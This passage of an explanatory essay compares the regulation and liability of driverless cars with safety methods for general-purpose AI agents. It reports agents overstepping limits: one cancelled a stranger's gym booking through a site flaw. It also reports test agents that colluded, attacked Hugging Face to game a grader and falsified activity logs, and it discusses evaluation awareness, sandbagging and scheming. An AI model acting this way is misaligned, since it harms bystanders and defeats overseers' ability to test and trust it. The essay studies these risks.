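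The mileage requirement can reveal frequent faults but provides little evidence about crash rates. A system that crashed once every 100,000 miles, about five times as often as human drivers, would still have a 61% chance (e⁻⁰·⁵) of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

The California DMV therefore depends heavily on the company's safety case. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies must submit a comprehensive description of the case, including which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports their claims. The department prescribes no particular standard because none covers all of automated driving. Companies do not have to submit all the evidence, which the department says may be highly technical and voluminous. This is practical, but a reviewer who reads only a description may miss weaknesses in the evidence, such as tests of lane closures that all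 used the same cones.

The department also stopped collecting reports every time a test driver switches the system off, because many of these were routine precautions. Companies now report when a test driver takes over after a malfunction or a loss of performance that keeps the system from driving reliably. The new reports should be easier to interpret, but if a test driver takes over because a car in working order has misread a row of cones, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

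The new rules let the DMV respond to a problem in stages. It can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather in which its cars drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Repeated or severe violations can still lead to suspension or revocation. Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023, whereas Waymo lost only its access to freeways in November 2026.

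Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that companies must also answer a police notice of a traffic violation within 72 hours. Koopman told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what matters is what the notice leads to. The notices should be most useful as data, because a hundred of them for the same illegal turn are evidence of one software fault, and the DMV can use them to decide on a restriction.

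### Approval before release in Europe, Britain and China

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval before it can put a new type of vehicle on the market. Independent testers examine the vehicle, and a national authority issues the certificate. A 2022 EU regulation extends this system to fully automated vehicles. For these, the authority also reviews the safety case and how the manufacturer manages safety. The regulation originally limited manufacturers to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and national governments still decide where the vehicles may operate.

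United Nations Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the EU also apply, is narrower. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h since a 2022 amendment. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which they planned to put to a vote in June 2026. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case and report problems after release. The United States does not take part in the UN system of mutual approvals, so American companies would have to meet the new regulation only in countries that adopt it.

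Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the competing safety standards. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make roads safer overall. Each authorised vehicle has a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and it set up a separate permit scheme so that pilot passenger services could begin in 2026.

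China has no single national law on driverless cars. Since November 2023, central ministries have run a pilot programme in which carmakers apply together with a vehicle operator and a host city, and submit test results and a safety assessment. The ministries approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025. Robotaxi companies mostly get their permits from cities such as Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuhan, which have their own rules.

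Approval before release lets someone outside the company examine the evidence before the public is exposed to the risk, though the authority still relies mainly on the manufacturer's own file. Approval can also slow down repairs, because a company may have to return to the authority before making a major change to the driving software. That delay is useful when the change has a hidden fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did, but when the change is a repair, it leaves the existing fault in use for longer.

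| Regime | Is a safety case required? | Who reviews it? | Who is liable after a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | No | Nobody before release; NHTSA can investigate later | State law decides |
| California | Yes, as a description | The DMV | The courts decide, under negligence and product liability law |
| European Union | Yes | A national approval authority | National law decides; manufacturers are liable for defects |
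| UN Regulation No. 157 | Safety documentation and an audit | An approval authority | Not covered |
| Britain | Detailed rules still to come under the 2024 Act | A government agency | The insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible |
| China | A safety assessment in the national pilot | Central ministries and cities | Local rules vary; in Shenzhen, the owner or operator pays first if there is no driver |

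### Who pays after a crash?

Britain's arrangement is the simplest for a victim, who can claim from the vehicle's insurer without proving what went wrong in the software. The insurer and the manufacturer can resolve that later. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault, which has a similar effect. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, also makes clear that software counts as a product, so its maker is liable if a defect in it injures someone.

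American law is less settled. The German ethics commission favoured product liability, under which an injured person must prove that the product was defective. Koopman and Widen think that victims should also be able to sue for ordinary negligence, with the manufacturer held responsible for the automated driver as if that driver were a person. This would make simple cases much cheaper. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits someone, a witness or a traffic camera can show that it drove negligently. Finding the defect in its neural network could take years and require several expert witnesses.

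They also warn against shifting blame onto whichever human is nearest. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors did not charge the company, although federal investigators found serious deficiencies in its safety culture. A robotaxi has no safety driver, but a remote assistant who gave a wrong answer could be blamed in the same way.

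These liability rules do little to keep robotaxis out of closed lanes until somebody gets hurt. A road worker who jumps clear of a robotaxi usually has no injury to claim for, so the company pays no damages. Preventing the next entry is up to the company, or to a regulator willing to act before a crash.

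## Do safety methods for driverless cars work for general-purpose AI?

Operating domains, automation levels and crash rates suit a machine that does one job. Since 2023, researchers have tried to apply the same methods to AI agents, which are general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, with software that lets them act. A person gives an agent a goal, and it chooses its own steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Methods for restricting what a system can do have transferred fairly well, but methods for measuring how safe it is have not, mainly because nobody can list the tasks an agent will face and there is no agreement on which harms to count.

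### A taxi ride and a gym class

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved the man up to third. He had not asked for anyone's removal and immediately told the agent to reverse it, but it could not restore the booking.

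The table compares this job with the six-mile robotaxi trip across San Francisco.

| | Robotaxi trip | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|
| Range of goals | Reach one address safely and legally | Whatever the user types next |
| Range of actions | Steer, brake, accelerate, signal | Anything its tools and the websites allow, including functions the booking page does not show |
| Measure of success | Arrival, and crashes or violations per mile | The man's place in the queue, which improved although the agent had done wrong |
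| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes per million miles | None, since nobody counts how often human assistants cancel strangers' bookings |
| Restricting the environment | The company can keep the car off freeways | The user can limit accounts and tools, but a flaw in a website can undo the limit |

The main difference between driverless cars and general-purpose AI is generality, not autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates a Waymo car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on four scales from 0 to 5. The car scored higher on autonomy (4 against 3) and on power to affect the world (4 against 3). They tied at 4 on the complexity of their goals, because a car has to balance safety, speed and comfort. Claude scored higher only on generality (3 against 2). That model is now old, and today's agents would probably match the car on autonomy.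 Still, the ratings suggest that a very autonomous machine can be easier to assure than a less autonomous one if it does only one thing.

### Worries that hardly arise in a car

A car's planner can choose a bad path, but it cannot open accounts or send messages. Even when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, they were following a route to a destination.

General agents have gone much further outside their tasks. In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity exercises that each agent was supposed to complete alone. According to Lu and Bengio, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software-installation service that they had turned into a message board. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had found a shortcut to the correct answers, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated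 grader worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate, although the grader checked only whether the answers were correct. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its peers were doing it.

Acting differently in a test is also mainly a problem with general agents. A planner may drive differently in a simulator because the images differ from real ones, but it has no reason to drive better there. Engineers can program a narrow machine to behave differently in tests, as Volkswagen's did with diesel cars that cut emissions during official tests, but a general agent can develop this behaviour without anyone programming it. Lu and Bengio warn that a capable agent might detect an evaluation and change its behaviour or hide what it can do. Investigators found that about 7% of the OpenAI agents they examined had tried to make the activity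 record show a different command from the one they had run.

Test results are less reliable when an agent can recognise tests and behaves better in them. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. It would then misbehave in only one test in 10,000. A run of 3,000 tests has a 95% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tests, but only a 26% chance of exposing this one (1 − e⁻⁰·³). Ten times as many tests would probably expose it, but engineers would still underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten.

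### Problems that cars and agents share

Driverless cars and general-purpose AI agents can both satisfy a badly specified objective in a way nobody wanted, as the gym agent did and as the simulated cars did when they collected points for waiting at red lights. Engineers write a car's reward function once and can search it for loopholes, but an agent gets a new objective with every request. Users leave most of the limits unstated because it doesn't occur to them to say, for example, that the agent shouldn't cancel a stranger's booking.

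Unfamiliar situations also cause trouble for both driving software and language models. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, writes that, according to Cruise, the car's model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected accurate lidar data. She argues that both kinds of system rest on the same statistical principles, so both will struggle when the world does not match their training data.

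She was too pessimistic about crashes in her 2023 article. She wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but the later insurance institute study found no sign that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind more often. Her warning that failures would be hard to predict has proved more accurate, as the failures involving closed lanes and school buses showed.

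Testing can miss rare failures in both driverless cars and general-purpose AI. If an agent makes a serious error once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it, yet a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce ten such errors daily. By the formula for test miles, a company would need about 300,000 error-free tests to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than one in 100,000. Those tests would have to be a fair sample of real use. Engineers can describe the range of lane closures a car might encounter, but there is no similar description of everything people might ask an agent to do.

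### When the general model is in the car

A general-purpose model in a vehicle raises some of these problems, but not most, as long as it can only describe a scene or propose a path. Waymo's vision-language model, for example, does not control a browser or an email account.

A general-purpose model still makes mistakes when it is used to drive a car. Wang and colleagues warn that generative models can produce plausible but incorrect outputs, and expect that carmakers will need to surround them with protective systems. A model can also behave differently when it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra erred towards caution when it refused to drive a Toyota that it had identified as real, but a company that had tested it only in simulation would have been wrong about how it behaves in a real car.

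Protective systems of this kind may also help AI agents that act only through software. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a guardrail that monitors an agent's actions and replaces a risky one with a safe one, much as the backup controller described earlier applies the brakes when the following distance is too short. In simulations, the guardrail kept agents from crashing cars and from going bankrupt in online commerce. Collisions and bankruptcy are easy to define in advance, but harms like the gym cancellation are harder to define because someone has to think of them first.

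### Can a general model have an operating domain?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its risk without specifying what it is for. She proposes defining an operating domain for AI that covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected groups it might affect and the assets at stake. Each intended use would get its own risk assessment. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

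The idea of an operating domain has spread beyond driverless cars. The European Union's aviation safety agency defines one for any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways, argues that all AI applications would benefit from the requirements that already guide self-driving vehicles. It also warns that engineers who have to retrain a model may also have to revise its domain, which is slow and expensive.

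Limits on a general-purpose model's inputs are hard to enforce. A car can check whether it is within its limits by comparing its position with a map or measuring the fog. But a request for help with a short story may contain a medical question, and the software has to interpret the words to detect it. Limits on actions are clearer. If the gym's system had blocked changes to other people's bookings, the agent's bad decision would have harmed nobody.

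*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) takes this approach further. It has designers specify an agent's reference documents, tools and approval steps in advance, and says this turns a general model into a specialised "job performer". Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, reply that a system built on a general model is still general, however tightly designers restrict it, because it keeps the model's biases and persuasive errors. They are right about text, since a summary that leaves out a crucial fact can do harm even if the agent takes no forbidden action. But the restrictions can still rule out whole classes of action, which is much of what an operating domain does for a car.

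The restriction also has to hold when the AI system looks for a way around it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the installation service. A routing error once sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared for, but the car's software had not been trying to get around the restriction.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

Scales of automation are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment from a distance, and cites SAE's levels as proof that a scale can anchor regulation. Two recent scales for agents show what there is to borrow:

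| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single automated task | Operator |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take control | Collaborator |
| 3 | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Consultant |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Approver |
| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Observer |

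The first adapts SAE's levels directly, including a level 0 (not shown) for systems with no autonomy. The second comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. This separation is probably the most useful idea to take from SAE, whose levels also describe who does what, not how well they do it. Some other scales don't separate autonomy from ability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) presents the driving levels alongside other scales, including one that measures ability by ranking systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, up to a week or a month.

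The analogy between SAE's driving levels and levels of autonomy for AI agents fails at Level 4. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating domain, but "certain circumstances" means little for an agent until someone specifies them. SAE's levels also divide up a single task, driving, whereas an agent might draft a letter and delete a folder in the same minute, and the user may want to approve only the deletion.

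General-purpose AI also has no general equivalent of the minimal risk condition. An agent can usually stop, but stopping did not restore the stranger's place in the gym class. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a level at which the agent decides when to hand control back to a person. As in Level 3 driving, this only works if the person is ready to take over. The agent must also recognise that it needs help, and the gym agent gave no sign of doing so.

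The highest level of autonomy means something very different for a general-purpose agent than for a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere but would still only drive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the people a fully autonomous agent works for would lose control of it, so full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the agent's effects are contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want.

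Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves. A certificate would help a company decide whether to let another firm's agent into its systems. It would need frequent renewal, though, since a new tool or a longer memory can change what an agent does even if the underlying model stays the same.

### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, and cited self-driving vehicles as a precedent. In its sketch of a safety case, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million per year. Developers would argue that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. They would list the dangerous abilities it would need and show by testing that it lacks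 them.

Nobody could check that objective against experience. By the formula used for test miles, it would take 30 million years without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate was low enough. Waymo can compare the crashes it predicted with those that occurred, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to compare with their predictions. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking.

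Laboratories have adopted the idea anyway. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February that once a model has certain dangerous capabilities, a corporate governance body must approve its safety case before general release. In September, it said it was extending such reviews to large internal deployments of models that could do advanced AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, finds that the policy still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

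Anthropic has published something close to a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". The report avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing risk without arguing that this risk met a level set in advance. Waymo's board, by contrast, approves the company's targets before the evaluation begins. An internal Anthropic team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report and agreed with the overall rating, though they questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

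Outside reviewers have since been more critical. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found new problems that affect what the case covers and how far it can support a decision. Such public disagreement is a useful check on developers that write their own safety cases.

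Safety cases for AI also depend on safeguards that can lapse. According to the summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, so they could no longer show how much more capable a new model was. Once tests saturate, they cannot support an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

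The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have borrowed the finished safety case but left out most of the process behind it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced hazards throughout its design, and passing its tests is only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly argue, after training, that tests found nothing seriously wrong. The paper's proposals are for safety cases to cover choices about training data and methods, a running log of hazards, and a named owner who accepts the remaining risk. These practices could transfer to general-purpose AI because none of them requires a crash rate. Feakins and colleagues doubt that mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour will transfer to large general models.

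They also object to definitions that count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A badly specified goal can do harm well below that level, and it is unclear when it should count as a hazard. Such a definition would exclude the gym cancellation, whereas a car company has to record minor collisions as well as fatal ones.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, identify three further breaks with traditional engineering:

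- Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.
- Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so developers often argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. This resembles a positive risk balance, but often without a reliable measurement of the human side.
- A business that builds on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Waymo decides when to change its own software, so it can at least review each release.

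### Should narrow systems come first?

Relins and Birks, writing about policing, argue for "technological parsimony", which means using a narrow tool wherever one would do the job. When a tool decides whether two photographs show the same face, there is a correct answer for every pair, so developers can measure its error rate and compare it between ethnic groups. When a general model summarises a witness statement, there is no single correct output, and the summary can mislead even if every sentence is true. Having an officer check the summary helps less than it seems to, because the officer must read the whole statement to be sure, which is the work the model was meant to save.

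They want agencies to document why no narrow tool is suitable before using a general one, and they want to pause operational use of general models in policing until there is evidence of how the models perform there. They even see the difficulty of building narrow AI as an advantage, because it limits the number of systems to what auditors can handle.

Cummings holds a related view, based on her work on cars and aircraft. She wants regulators to define operating boundaries for systems that use AI and to issue permits accordingly. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she points out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and she rejects putting such models in control of weapons or nuclear reactors. *Assured autonomy* (2025) cites her proposal to prohibit generative AI from controlling weapons until engineers can model and predict its hallucinations (confident false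 outputs). The argument about hallucinations is stronger than the one about varying answers, because developers can make a model's answers more repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong in ways nobody predicted.

Narrow tools are preferable only if they are good enough, as they often are for matching faces. In driving, some of the worst failures came from software that did not understand what cones or an officer's gestures meant, and general models did better than some specialised ones in tests of rare situations. A system that uses a general model to interpret the scene but has very few possible actions may be safer than a purely narrow one, even though it is harder to test.

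The history of driverless cars also shows that assuring a narrow system can be slow and expensive. A timeline in slides from the National Academies puts the first fully driverless ride on public roads in 2015, six years after Google's project began. The Phoenix service opened to the general public in 2020, and the cars were still entering closed lanes in 2026. Cummings adds that the work never ends, because vehicles, roadworks and traffic patterns keep changing. Some of those years went into inventing the technology, so the next system may take less time. But if each use of a general model needed even a small fraction of this effort, most uses would never be assured.

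Khlaaf proposes assessing one use at a time instead of waiting for a method that covers every use. Developers could start with the uses where mistakes would do the most damage. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can reliably identify these in advance. For example, summarizing an incident report looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may rely on the summary to decide whether someone needs protection.
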